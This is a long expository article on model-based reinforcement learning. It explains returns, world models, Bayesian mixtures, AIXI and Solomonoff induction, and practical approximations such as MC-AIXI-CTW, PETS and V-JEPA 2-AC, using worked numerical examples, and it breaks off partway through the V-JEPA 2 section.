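# Model-based reinforcement learning and the comparison of current AI systems with AIXI

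## How an agent predicts outcomes and chooses actions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns how to act from a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. In model-based reinforcement learning, the system also learns to predict the results of its actions, and it takes the action with the highest predicted reward. AIXI, defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical ideal of this kind of agent. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers compare real systems with it and disagree about how closely those systems approximate it.

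### Actions, observations and rewards

An agent chooses actions, and its environment is everything outside it that those actions affect. The agent picks an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the agent picks again. For a chess program, the action is a move and the observation is the board after the opponent's reply. The reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise.

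Aslanides's *AIXIjs*, a web demonstration of AIXI and its relatives, defines both the policy and the environment in terms of the history, which is the full record of past actions, observations and rewards. The policy takes in the history and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment takes in the history and the action just chosen, and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward.

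Much of the field works with a state instead of the full history. A state is a smaller summary that keeps everything from the past that is still relevant to the future. In chess, the board position is very nearly such a summary. In poker, the visible cards are not enough, because an opponent's earlier bets are evidence about the cards in their hand. When no one can give the agent a good summary, it is safer to start from the full history, as AIXI does.

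What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of its future rewards, usually with later rewards counted for less. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, write the return from time *t* as

*rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …*

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The choice of γ can change the behaviour completely. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 in five steps' time. At γ = 0.9 the delayed reward is worth 2 × 0.9⁵, or about 1.18, and waiting is better. At γ = 0.8 it is worth about 0.66, and the agent should take the 1.

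Rewards arrive one at a time, so the agent has to estimate its future return. A value function estimates the return from a situation, or from an action taken in it, given the policy the agent will follow afterwards. By the Bellman equation, the value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the situation the action leads to. For example, an endless stream of rewards of 1 has a value of 10 when γ = 0.9, which satisfies the equation because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. An agent with a good value function can judge a chess move by the position it produces, without calculating the rest of the game.

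### Prediction and its score

A world model predicts the observations and rewards that follow from given actions. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, a paper on human learning, illustrates this with a driver at a junction. The driver's model includes both the fact that a left turn leads to Cedar Street and how desirable it is to be there.

Moerland and colleagues define a model by the reversible access it gives an agent. An agent at a junction can predict the result of turning left, return to the junction in its model, and predict the result of turning right. On the real road, it has to continue from wherever the first turn took it. Reversible access lets the agent plan, which means comparing actions by their predicted consequences before taking any of them.

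The simplest learned model is a table of counts. Moerland and colleagues estimate the probability of a result by dividing the number of times it followed an action in a given state by the number of times the agent took that action there. If a lever has paid on 7 of 10 pulls, its estimated chance of paying on the next pull is 0.7. Larger problems need a neural network or another method that can generalise to new situations, because a table covering every possible situation would be impossibly big.

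Log-loss is the usual score for a learned predictor, whether a table or a network. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to what actually happened, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Suppose a lever pays on 70% of pulls. A predictor that gives a payout probability 0.7 loses 0.51 bits when the lever pays and 1.74 bits when it does not, an average of 0.88. A predictor that gives 0.9 loses only 0.15 bits on a payout but 3.32 on a miss, an average of 1.10, which is worse than the 1 bit lost by always giving 0.5. The average is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true frequency, so training a predictor to reduce its log-loss tends to make its probabilities more accurate, with a heavy penalty for overconfidence.

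The table of counts has the lowest possible log-loss on the data it was built from, but it can still predict the next observation very badly. After three payouts in three pulls, it assigns probability 1 to a payout, so the first miss has probability 0 and the loss is infinite. One remedy is to average the predictions of several hypotheses, as the lever example below does.

Accurate predictions don't determine what an agent should do, because that also depends on its goal. An accurate model of chess is equally useful to a player who is trying to win and to a parent who is trying to lose to a child without being caught. An agent's log-loss, which measures its prediction error, can improve without any increase in its return, the total reward it receives. For example, its predictor might improve for weeks by forecasting the weather better while remaining wrong about the effects of the one action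 that matters for return.

### Learning with and without a model

An agent can choose actions without a world model. Janner (2020), in *Model-based reinforcement learning*, describes a model-based agent as one that predicts "what will happen if I do x?" and a model-free agent as one that skips that step and learns a policy directly. Many model-free methods instead learn a value function and derive the policy from it.

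*The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, a paper on food choice, gives the example of someone who stops at the same coffee shop every day on the way to work, more or less automatically. When the shop is closed for maintenance one day, a different kind of process has to change the routine to having coffee at home.

Some invented numbers bring out the difference. Suppose the commuter learns purely model-free, and years of good coffee have given "go to the shop" a stored value of 8 while "make coffee at home" stands at 5. The standard learning rule, as Berwian, Hitchock and colleagues (2025), in *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, set it out, moves the stored value part of the way towards each new reward:

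*new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)*

The term in brackets is the prediction error, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.2. The first morning the commuter finds the door locked, the reward is 0 and the stored value drops from 8 to 6.4. That is still more than 5, so the commuter goes again. The value drops to 5.12 after the second morning and to about 4.1 after the third. That is less than 5, so the commuter makes coffee at home on the fourth morning.

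A commuter with a world model reads the notice in the shop window the evening before. The notice changes one prediction, that going to the shop leads to coffee. The commuter compares the options again, gets 0 for the shop and 5 for home, and makes no wasted trips.

People seem to both look up stored values and simulate the future. In *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, Drummond and Niv (2024) describe two decision systems in the brain, one automatic and one deliberative, that run on qualitatively different algorithms. They say that neither is irrational. An agent might want the automatic system because looking up a stored value takes almost no computation at the moment of choice. Simulating the future takes a lot, and the simulation may be wrong. Janner points out that small errors compound when an agent strings predictions together. If each step of a forecast has a 99%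 chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a 50-step forecast has only about a 60% chance of being entirely right.

The two approaches overlap. *Model-Based RL* (2026), a set of lecture slides from McGill University, lists two uses for real experience: improving the model, and improving the value function or policy directly. An agent can do both with the same data. In Dyna, an early algorithm by Richard Sutton, the agent learns a model, uses it to generate simulated experience, and trains on that experience much as a model-free learner trains on real experience.

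Researchers also define "model-based reinforcement learning" differently. Moerland and colleagues reserve the term for methods that use a model and also store a learned policy or value function covering the whole problem. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, qualifies because it uses the rules of the game as its model and learns both a policy and a value function. Their definition excludes an agent that learns a model but plans afresh at every step without storing a general solution. Taken literally, that would exclude AIXI. Aslanides uses the term more broadly and counts any agent that learns about its environment by Bayesian reasoning as model-based. The broader use suits a comparison with AIXI better, because that comparison concerns whether a system chooses actions by predicting their consequences, whether or not it also stores a policy or value function.

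### Two levers and two hypotheses

A very small Bayesian agent illustrates how prediction and choice work together. On each turn, the agent pulls either the left or the right lever and receives a reward of 1 or 0. It starts with two hypotheses about the levers, A and B, and gives each a probability of 0.5.

| | Chance that left pays | Chance that right pays |
|---|---|---|
| Under hypothesis A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
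| Under hypothesis B | 0.2 | 0.6 |

To predict, the agent averages the hypotheses' predictions, weighting each hypothesis by its current probability. This average, called a mixture, gives a payout probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 for the left lever and 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45 for the right lever. Since a payout is worth 1, these are also the expected rewards. The agent pulls the left lever because its expected reward is slightly higher.

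The lever pays nothing. That result had probability 0.2 under A and 0.8 under B, and the mixture gave it 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, and divides by the probability the mixture gave to it:

- A: 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.2
- B: 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8

With the new weights, the left lever has an expected reward of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The right lever has an expected reward of 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the agent switches to the right lever.

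One miss was enough to change the agent's behaviour because the two hypotheses disagree strongly about the left lever. They disagree less about the right one, so a miss there shifts the weights less. If the right lever now fails too, the weight on B falls only from 0.8 to about 0.70, and right remains the better choice at 0.51 against 0.38 for left. The agent returns to the left lever only after three misses in a row on the right. The timing of these switches follows from the weights rather than from a programmed rule.

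However many pulls the agent makes, the mixture's total log-loss is at most one bit more than that of the better hypothesis. The probability the mixture gives to any whole sequence of results is a weighted sum of the probabilities under A and B, with each starting weight equal to one half. That sum is at least half the larger of the two probabilities, and halving a probability adds one bit to its log-loss.

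The guarantee compares the mixture with the hypotheses it contains, so it is much less useful if both hypotheses are wrong. Suppose the left lever actually pays with probability 0.7 and the right with 0.9. Payouts on the left keep moving weight towards A, under which the right lever is poor, so the agent may never discover that the right lever is better. In this case, the chance that it never pulls the right lever is 4 in 7. The "grain of truth" condition rules out such cases by requiring that the agent's set of hypotheses cont  the process that generates its data. The condition does not by itself ensure that the agent explores enough. This agent looks only one pull ahead, so it does not value a pull for the information it might provide.

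AIXI predicts in the same way, but it uses every computable hypothesis instead of two. It takes their starting weights from the Solomonoff prior, which halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit in the program that expresses it. AIXI also plans over its whole future, while the lever agent considers only one pull. How far do current AI systems, including language models that act through text, code and tools, work like the lever agent, predicting what each action would bring and choosing by comparison? How far do they work like AIXI, the ideal version of that agent?

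## AIXI, the ideal agent, and programs derived from it

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) defines AIXI in a single equation. The equation incorporates a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, which describes a predictor that takes no actions.

### Predicting with every program

Suppose a predictor reads a sequence of bits and must give a probability for the next one. Any program that prints bits is a possible explanation of the sequence. The Solomonoff prior gives each program a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024. Solomonoff's theory uses a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1.

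Hutter connects the prior with two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the facts, so the predictor keeps every program that fits the data. William of Ockham preferred the simplest explanation, so it gives shorter programs more weight.

Solomonoff induction is prediction with these weights. The probability that the next bit is 0 is the total weight of all programs that print the sequence so far and then a 0, divided by the total weight of all programs that print the sequence so far. Suppose the data are "01" repeated twenty times. A program that prints "01" forever might take 12 bits. A program that prints "01" twenty times and then switches to 1s has to store the number 20 and a second instruction, so it might take 20 bits. Both fit the data, but the shorter one has 2⁸, or 256, times the weight. If these were the only two programs that fit, the next bit would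 be 0 with probability 256/257.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. In this theory, the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, determines the language. Switching to another machine lengthens the shortest program for a sequence by at most a constant, the size of a translator between the two languages. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, points out that the number of wrong predictions therefore also changes by at most a constant. The effect on AIXI's choice of actions has no such limit, which matters for whether AIXI can serve as an ideal.

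How good are the predictions? Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give a bound for the version that AIXI uses, where the programs also take the agent's actions as input. Call the true environment μ, and let K(μ), its Kolmogorov complexity, be the length of the shortest program for it. Then, over any number of steps,

*expected total squared error ≤ K(μ) × ln 2*

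The squared error at one step is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each possible next event.

The proof extends the argument about the lever agent's log-loss. The mixture contains the true environment with weight at least 2^(−K(μ)), so it gives any sequence of results at least that fraction of its true probability. Its total log-loss is therefore at most K(μ) bits worse than that of a predictor that uses the true environment's probabilities. At each step, the squared error is at most the expected excess log-loss, measured with natural logarithms. The factor ln 2 converts bits to that unit.

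If the shortest program for an environment has 1,000 bits, the expected total squared error is at most 693, even over an infinite future. A prediction that is off by 0.1 on a yes-or-no outcome has a squared error of 0.02, so the expected number of predictions at least that far off is at most about 35,000. The bound doubles if the shortest program is twice as long. It covers only the results of actions the agent takes, so predictions about a lever the agent never pulls may remain inaccurate.

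### The AIXI equation

To turn the predictor into an agent, AIXI needs a way to choose actions. The choice is simplest to work out backwards from the last step of the agent's life. At that step, the best action is the one with the highest average reward over everything the environment might return. One step earlier, each action can lead to several results, and each result leads to a last step whose best value is already known. The action's value is the average, over those results, of the immediate reward plus that best value. The same calculation is repeated for each earlier step, back to the present.

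The calculation, called expectimax, alternates between taking a maximum over the agent's actions and taking an average over percepts, which the agent does not control. A percept is an observation together with its reward. A chess program does a similar calculation, but it uses the opponent's reply that is worst for the program where AIXI uses an average.

In Hutter's equation, AIXI's action at step t is

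*aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))*

where the parentheses after each max or Σ show what it ranges over.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t and m | The current step and the last step of the agent's life |
| aₜ, oₜ, rₜ | The action, observation and reward at step t |
| arg max, max | Take the action that makes everything to the right largest (arg max gives the action, max gives its value) |
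| Σ(oₜrₜ) | Add up over every possible percept at step t |
| [rₜ + … + rₘ] | The return, from now to the end of life |
| q | A program, serving as a hypothesis about the environment |
| U | The universal Turing machine that runs the program |
| U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | Given these actions, q prints exactly these observations and rewards |
| ℓ(q) | The length of q in bits |
| 2^(−ℓ(q)) | The weight of q under the Solomonoff prior |

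The last sum in the equation takes the place of an explicit Bayes' rule. It covers only programs that reproduce the agent's real past, so it excludes a program as soon as that program prints something that did not happen. The weights of the remaining programs don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their total would scale the value of every action equally, so it would not change the agent's choice.

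The programs in this equation are deterministic, but the lever hypotheses are probabilistic, so the lever example uses an equivalent form that Veness and colleagues also give. In this form, the last sum runs over probabilistic environments. Each environment's weight, 2^(−K), where K is its complexity, is multiplied by the probability it assigns to the percepts.

### Two levers with unequal weights

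Suppose hypothesis A takes 3 bits to write down and hypothesis B takes 5, which are invented lengths, far too short for a real language. The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, a ratio of 4 to 1, and scaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. As before, the left lever pays with probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B, and the right lever pays with probability 0.3 under A and 0.6 under B. The agent has two pulls left.

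| First pull | Result | Chance of result | New weight on A | Best second pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Pays | 0.68 | 0.94 | Left, worth 0.765 |
| Left | Misses | 0.32 | 0.50 | Left, worth 0.50 |
| Right | Pays | 0.36 | 0.67 | Left, worth 0.60 |
| Right | Misses | 0.64 | 0.875 | Left, worth 0.725 |

Each starting action is worth the average, over its two results, of the immediate reward plus the best second pull:

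- Left: 0.68 × (1 + 0.765) + 0.32 × (0 + 0.50) = 1.36
- Right: 0.36 × (1 + 0.60) + 0.64 × (0 + 0.725) = 1.04

The agent pulls left. If the left lever fails, the agent pulls it again, whereas the agent with equal starting weights switched after one failure. Each failure on the left is four times as likely under B as under A, so it divides the ratio of A to B by four. The ratio falls from 4:1 to 1:1 after one failure, when the left lever is still slightly better (0.50 against 0.45), and to 1:4 after two, when the right lever is better (0.54 against 0.32). The two extra bits in B's description make the starting ratio 4:1 instead of 1:1, so the agent needs one more failure before it switches.

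Over two pulls, the first result has no value to the agent, because left is the better second pull in any case. Over three pulls, the agent can use what it learns by switching to the right lever after two failures, which raises its expected return to 2.075, compared with 2.04 for pulling left every time. AIXI's exploration comes from the same calculation on a larger scale. It has no separate bonus for curiosity, and the value of an experiment is only the extra reward that its result might make possible.

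### What AIXI's optimality means

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from a Google DeepMind team that includes Hutter, defines AIXI as optimal because it has the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with each environment weighted by the Solomonoff prior. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment.

For example, with a lifetime of two lever pulls, the agent described above pulls left both times, whereas a rival agent always pulls right.

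| | Return if A is true | Return if B is true | Average with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then left | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.36 |
| Right, then right | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.72 |

If B is true, the rival earns three times as much as the AIXI-style agent. The AIXI-style agent has the higher average because B started with a low weight, so the 1.36 is no reason to favor it for anyone who thinks B deserved a higher weight.

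Shane Legg and Hutter turned this average into a measure of intelligence. An agent's Legg-Hutter score is

*Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)*

where π is the agent's policy, μ ranges over all computable environments, K(μ) is the complexity of μ, and V(π, μ) is the return that the policy can expect in μ, on a scale limited so that the sum stays finite. If A and B were the only environments, pulling left twice would score 1.6/8 + 0.4/32 = 0.2125, and pulling right twice would score 0.1125. The measure rewards breadth. A superb chess program that can do nothing else gains very little from the single environment it has mastered.

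AIXI has the highest possible score because the score is the quantity that AIXI maximises, so the score isn't independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. Any reason to doubt the weights in AIXI's prior is also a reason to doubt the measure, and Leike shows that some choices of universal machine make AIXI behave very badly.

Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison would be with an architecture together with its training method. To compare AIXI with a trained language model, researchers would first have to give AIXI the same training data. Even then, they say, a more specialised algorithm might do better on a given set of benchmarks. AIXI's advantage is certain only as the set of tasks widens towards all computable ones.

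### Why no computer can run AIXI

To weigh its hypotheses, AIXI must determine which programs reproduce the history. Some programs run forever without printing their next symbol, and no general method can identify them all. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. A computer can still run more and more programs side by side, adding a program's weight to the total whenever its output matches the data. The total rises towards the right value, but the computer can never determine how much is missing.

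Leike proves that AIXI is incomputable whichever universal machine defines its prior. The proof assumes that a program can compute AIXI's actions, and constructs an environment that uses this program to compute AIXI's action at each step. The agent's reward is 0 until it takes a different action, and 1 at every step from then on.

This environment would be computable, so AIXI would include it among its hypotheses with some weight w above zero. As AIXI kept receiving 0, it would learn to expect no reward from its own policy, and the expected value of that policy would fall below w. Deviating from the policy would still have an expected value of at least w, because this environment gives the maximum reward for deviating. AIXI would therefore have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction, so no program can compute AIXI's actions.

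Limit computability is a weaker condition than computability. A quantity is limit computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, even if nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Leike proves that an ε-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable for any ε above zero. That version always picks an action whose expected return is within ε of the best.

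The exact agent is harder because two actions can tie. Suppose both are worth exactly 0.5 and the program's estimates hover around that number. Which estimate is higher may keep changing forever, so an agent that must choose the higher one may never settle on an action. An agent that accepts any action within 0.01 of the best can choose without determining whether there is a tie.

Hutter had described AIXI as limit computable, but Leike concludes that it is not. His thesis proves this most directly for a related agent, by constructing an environment in which no limit computation can make exactly optimal choices. For AIXI, the thesis's summary of results lists a lower bound that does not rule out limit computability. The disagreement concerns only the exact agent. For engineers, the more serious difficulty is that limit computability puts no bound on how long the computation takes to reach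 a good answer. The ε-optimal agent's current guess may be poor after a thousand years of computing, and nothing in the calculation would reveal it.

### AIXItl and its cost

Hutter's own computable version, AIXItl, limits both the length and the running time of the programs. As Veness and colleagues describe it, the agent runs every program shorter than l bits for up to t computing steps in each cycle. Each program proposes an action, and the agent takes the action with the highest provable lower bound on its true value. The proof requirement prevents the agent from choosing an action because a program overestimated its reward.

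There are about 2^l bit strings shorter than l bits, so each cycle can take about t × 2^l computing steps, on top of the search for proofs. With l = 100, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs, and a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need around 40,000 years to run one step of each. A hundred bits is less than thirteen characters of ordinary text, so useful programs would mostly be far longer, and each additional bit doubles the computation. Hutter calls AIXItl provably optimal within its limits but still computationally intractable.

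Other early attempts were closer to what computers could do. Hutter lists a direct brute-force version of AIXI for repeated games in which two players each choose between two moves, such as the prisoner's dilemma. He also mentions a proposal by Sergey Pankov to sample programs at random according to their weights instead of running them all. According to Hutter, the most successful attempt did not use general programs at all.

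### MC-AIXI-CTW

Veness and colleagues built the program MC-AIXI-CTW from the AIXI equation. They kept the equation's structure but replaced the two parts that are impossible to compute in practice. They replaced the mixture of all programs with context tree weighting (CTW), a method from data compression, and the full expectimax calculation with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible futures by random sampling.

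The predictor starts by writing every action, observation and reward in binary. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. The paper gives a small example with three rules:

- If the last bit was 1, the next is 1 with probability 0.1.
- If the last bit was 0 and the one before it was 1, the probability is 0.3.
- If the last two bits were both 0, the probability is 0.5.

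In practice the predictor has to learn these probabilities. For each rule, it counts the 0s and 1s that have followed, and after *a* zeros and *b* ones it gives the next 1 a probability of (*b* + ½) / (*a* + *b* + 1). After three 1s in a row, the probability of another 1 is 0.875, so unlike the plain table of counts, the predictor never rules out a 0.

The predictor also has to learn which tree to use, which it does by averaging over all of them. Each tree has a prior weight of 2^(−Γ), where Γ is the number of bits needed to describe its shape, so small trees start with more weight. This weighting is the program's counterpart to the Solomonoff prior. There are 458,330 trees with a depth of at most 5 and about 210 billion with a depth of at most 6. The experiments used depths from 32 to 96, which allow too many trees for any computer to go through one at a time.

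CTW gets the exact average without doing so. At each point in the largest possible tree, there are two options. The predictor can stop and use a single pair of counts, or it can look at one more past bit and keep separate counts for each case. CTW gives half the weight to each option:

*weighted probability = ½ × (probability from the counts here) + ½ × (product of the weighted probabilities of the two branches)*

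Applying this rule from the bottom of the tree to the top covers every combination of stopping and splitting, and so every tree. Each new bit changes the counts along only one path from top to bottom, so a tree of depth 96 needs 97 updates for each new bit.

Two changes adapt the method to an agent. The predictor uses actions as context but does not predict them, because the agent chooses them. It also keeps a separate set of trees for each bit of the percept, so that it does not mix up reward bits with observation bits.

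The planner needs to estimate what each action is worth. For tic-tac-toe, the paper counts 9 actions and 19,683 possible observations. A full expectimax calculation over nine moves would have around 10⁴⁷ branches, even without counting different rewards. Tree search samples a few hundred or a few thousand of them, and builds up a tree of possible futures as it goes. Each simulation has four stages:

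1. Starting from the real history, the planner follows the tree it has built so far. At each choice it picks the action with the highest value of *average return + C × √(ln N / n)*. Here N is the number of simulations that have reached this point, n is the number that tried this action, and C is a constant. The average return is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The predictor supplies a random percept after each action.
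2. When the simulation reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, the planner adds it.
3. The planner then chooses actions at random, with the predictor still supplying percepts, until it reaches the planning horizon.
4. It adds the return from this simulated future to the averages along the path it followed.

The square-root term makes the planner return to actions it has rarely tried. After 100 simulations, the square root is about 1.07 for an action tried 4 times and 0.23 for one tried 90 times. With enough simulations, the estimates converge to the expectimax values for the predictor's model. During a simulation, the predictor also updates its counts as if the imagined percepts were real, then undoes the changes afterwards, so the planner can account for what the agent would learn from those percepts.

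The agent then takes its chosen action, updates the predictor with the real percept, and starts the search again. The update takes the same time however long the history is.

### What the program learned

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small tasks without giving it the rules. They let it learn with a lot of random exploration, then switched the exploration off and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles. It came close to the best possible result on eight of the tasks.

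| Task | Average reward per cycle | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 0.50 | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended tiger | 3.97 | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.24 | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.60 | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
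| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

Tiger is a good test of whether an agent values information. A tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Finding the gold gives a reward of 10, and finding the tiger gives a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and gives the tiger's correct position 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the door more likely to have the gold has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two reports that agree, the chance of being right is about 97%, and the expected reward for opening the door is about 6.7. The agent had to learn all of this from experience, including that listening helps locate the tiger.

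The extended version adds a chair. The agent can hear the tiger only while sitting and open a door only while standing, so it has to listen and then stand up before opening a door. When the researchers replaced the tree search with a simpler planner that averages random futures after each first action, the score fell from 3.97 to −0.97. On the other seven tasks, the simpler planner did as well or nearly as well. The researchers attribute this to their tasks depending more on an accurate model than on planning several steps ahead. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the predictor works well than that the planner does.

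The agent matched or beat U-Tree and Active-LZ, two rival methods that also learn from a raw history, on every task where the researchers could compare them. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because U-Tree had no public reference version and the researchers had to write and tune their own.

The ninth task was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent observes only part of the maze. It sees nearby walls and any food or ghosts in its line of sight, and it can smell food that is close enough. The game has about 10⁶⁰ possible states, and nobody knows the best possible score. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Its score improved with more experience and with more simulations.

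This was impressive in 2011 for an agent with no built-in knowledge of any of these games, but the agent learned very slowly. It needed five million cycles to play Kuhn poker well, a game with three cards and at most one bet per player. It needed half a million cycles to learn tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random.

### Why it did not scale

MC-AIXI-CTW is limited mainly by its set of hypotheses. AIXI's mixture includes any regularity that a program can express, while MC-AIXI-CTW's includes only those that appear within a fixed number of recent bits. In Pac-Man, each cycle takes 2 bits for the action, 16 for the observation and 8 for the reward. The agent's 96-bit context covers fewer than four cycles, so its predictions cannot take into account a ghost it observed ten moves earlier.

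Suffix trees also generalise poorly. Once a tree has split on a bit, the agent keeps separate counts for each case and learns nothing about one from the other, even when the difference is irrelevant. This is tolerable when an observation has 16 bits, but a small greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels has 56,448, and changing the brightness of one pixel produces a different string. Veness and colleagues write that it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound.

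If the environment's behaviour depends only on the last few cycles, its rules never change, and the predictor's trees are deep enough, the predictor's total squared error provably grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of cycles. Its average error per cycle therefore goes to zero. This guarantee does not extend to other environments, whereas AIXI's covers every computable environment.

Planning was the other obstacle. In theory, AIXI explores because its plans account for the rewards that new information will bring. This only works if an agent plans far enough ahead to reach those rewards, and the Pac-Man agent planned only four cycles ahead. The researchers had to add random actions to make it explore. Nearly every action was random at the start, and about 37% still were after 100,000 cycles. This is a large departure from AIXI's equation, which is meant to make random actions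 unnecessary.

The researchers suggested several improvements. In a preliminary experiment on the cheese maze, they replaced the random actions inside simulations with learned predictions of the planner's choices, and the agent performed significantly better. They also proposed trees that split on yes-or-no questions about the whole history instead of on recent bits. Such trees would let the agent remember the ghost, but someone would have to supply the right questions.

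In 2012, Hutter thought it feasible that a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW could learn hundreds of 1980s arcade games by trial and error, and wrote that this would be sensational. The breakthrough on such games came soon afterwards from a different method, DeepMind's deep Q-network. Leike recounts that it learned from the pixels on the screen and reached at least 75% of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 Atari games. It was model-free, using a neural network to estimate the value of each action without mixing hypotheses or searching through possible futures. The network could treat similar images in similar ways, which the suffix trees in MC-AIXI-CTW can't do.

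Recent variants of AIXI, such as Self-AIXI, move most of the planning into the predictor. But Genewein and colleagues still call practical, scalable algorithms elusive, and they acknowledge that the theory has not been the main force behind modern AI. So if current systems resemble AIXI, it is mostly not because their designers started from its equation.

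## How agents learn a world model and plan with it

Neural networks overcame the poor generalisation that limited MC-AIXI-CTW. The remaining difficulty is using a learned model that is always somewhat wrong. PETS and V-JEPA 2-AC use their models to compare possible actions again at every step. The Dreamer agents use theirs to generate simulated experience for training a policy. MuZero searches a tree of possible futures, as MC-AIXI-CTW did, but its model doesn't predict observations.

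### PETS: replanning at every step

PETS, short for "probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling", learns to control simulated machines. One of them is the half-cheetah, a running robot whose state is a list of 17 numbers and whose actions are lists of six. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained neural networks to predict how the state changes after an action. For each number in the state, a network gives a mean μ and a variance σ². Its loss for that number is

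*(μ − actual value)² / σ² + ln σ²*

which is the log-loss of a bell curve, apart from constants. Suppose a prediction is off by 2. The loss is 4 if σ = 1, about 2.39 if σ = 2 and about 3.02 if σ = 4. The network does best when its predicted uncertainty matches the size of its typical error.

The variance captures noise in the machine itself but does not account for errors that come from having too little data, so PETS trains five networks, each on its own random resample of the agent's experience. Their predictions tend to be similar in familiar situations and to differ in unfamiliar ones. Together the networks form a mixture like the lever agent's, except that the five hypotheses always have equal weight.

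To choose an action, PETS goes through these steps:

1. It draws a batch of action sequences at random.
2. For each sequence, it simulates 20 copies of the machine, starting from the current state. Each copy uses one of the five networks to sample its next state.
3. It scores the sequence by the total reward, averaged over the copies. The designers supply the reward as a formula, so the networks only have to predict states.
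4. It draws a new batch that is closer to the best-scoring sequences, and repeats this several times. This search is the cross-entropy method.
5. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the real result and plans again.

Engineers call this loop model predictive control. After each trial, PETS retrains its networks on all the data it has recorded, but it never learns a policy or a value function.

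On the half-cheetah task, PETS needed about one-eighth as much experience as Soft Actor-Critic and 1/125 as much as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), two standard model-free methods. On all four test tasks, it reached PPO's final performance in fewer than 100 trials. Until then, model-based agents with neural networks had usually learned fast but ended up performing worse than model-free ones.

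Chua and colleagues also tested simpler models with the same kind of planner. Networks that predicted a single outcome, with no variance and no ensemble, did worst. Adding either the variance or the ensemble helped, and using both worked best on every task except the easiest, balancing a pole on a cart. The method of simulating the uncertainty made much less difference. So most of the gain came from a better model, as it had for MC-AIXI-CTW on most of its tasks.

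The choice of search method still affected performance. When the planner used the simulator itself as a perfect model, the cross-entropy method earned significantly more reward on the half-cheetah than drawing the same number of action sequences (2,500) at random.

### V-JEPA 2-AC: planning towards a picture

PETS receives a short list of numbers that describes the machine it controls, but a robot with a camera receives images, and most of what is in an image has nothing to do with the task. Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta developed V-JEPA 2-AC in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). It applies the same replanning loop to a real robot arm, but predicts in a compressed representation of the image.

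The system learns in two stages. First, an encoder learns from more than a million hours of internet video. During training, patches of each video are hidden, and a second network predicts the encoder's representation of those patches rather than their pixels. The representation therefore tends to keep what is predictable, such as the position of a moving ball, and leave out details not worth predicting, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a shift from generating every detail of the future to predicting the aspects that are predictable and relevant.

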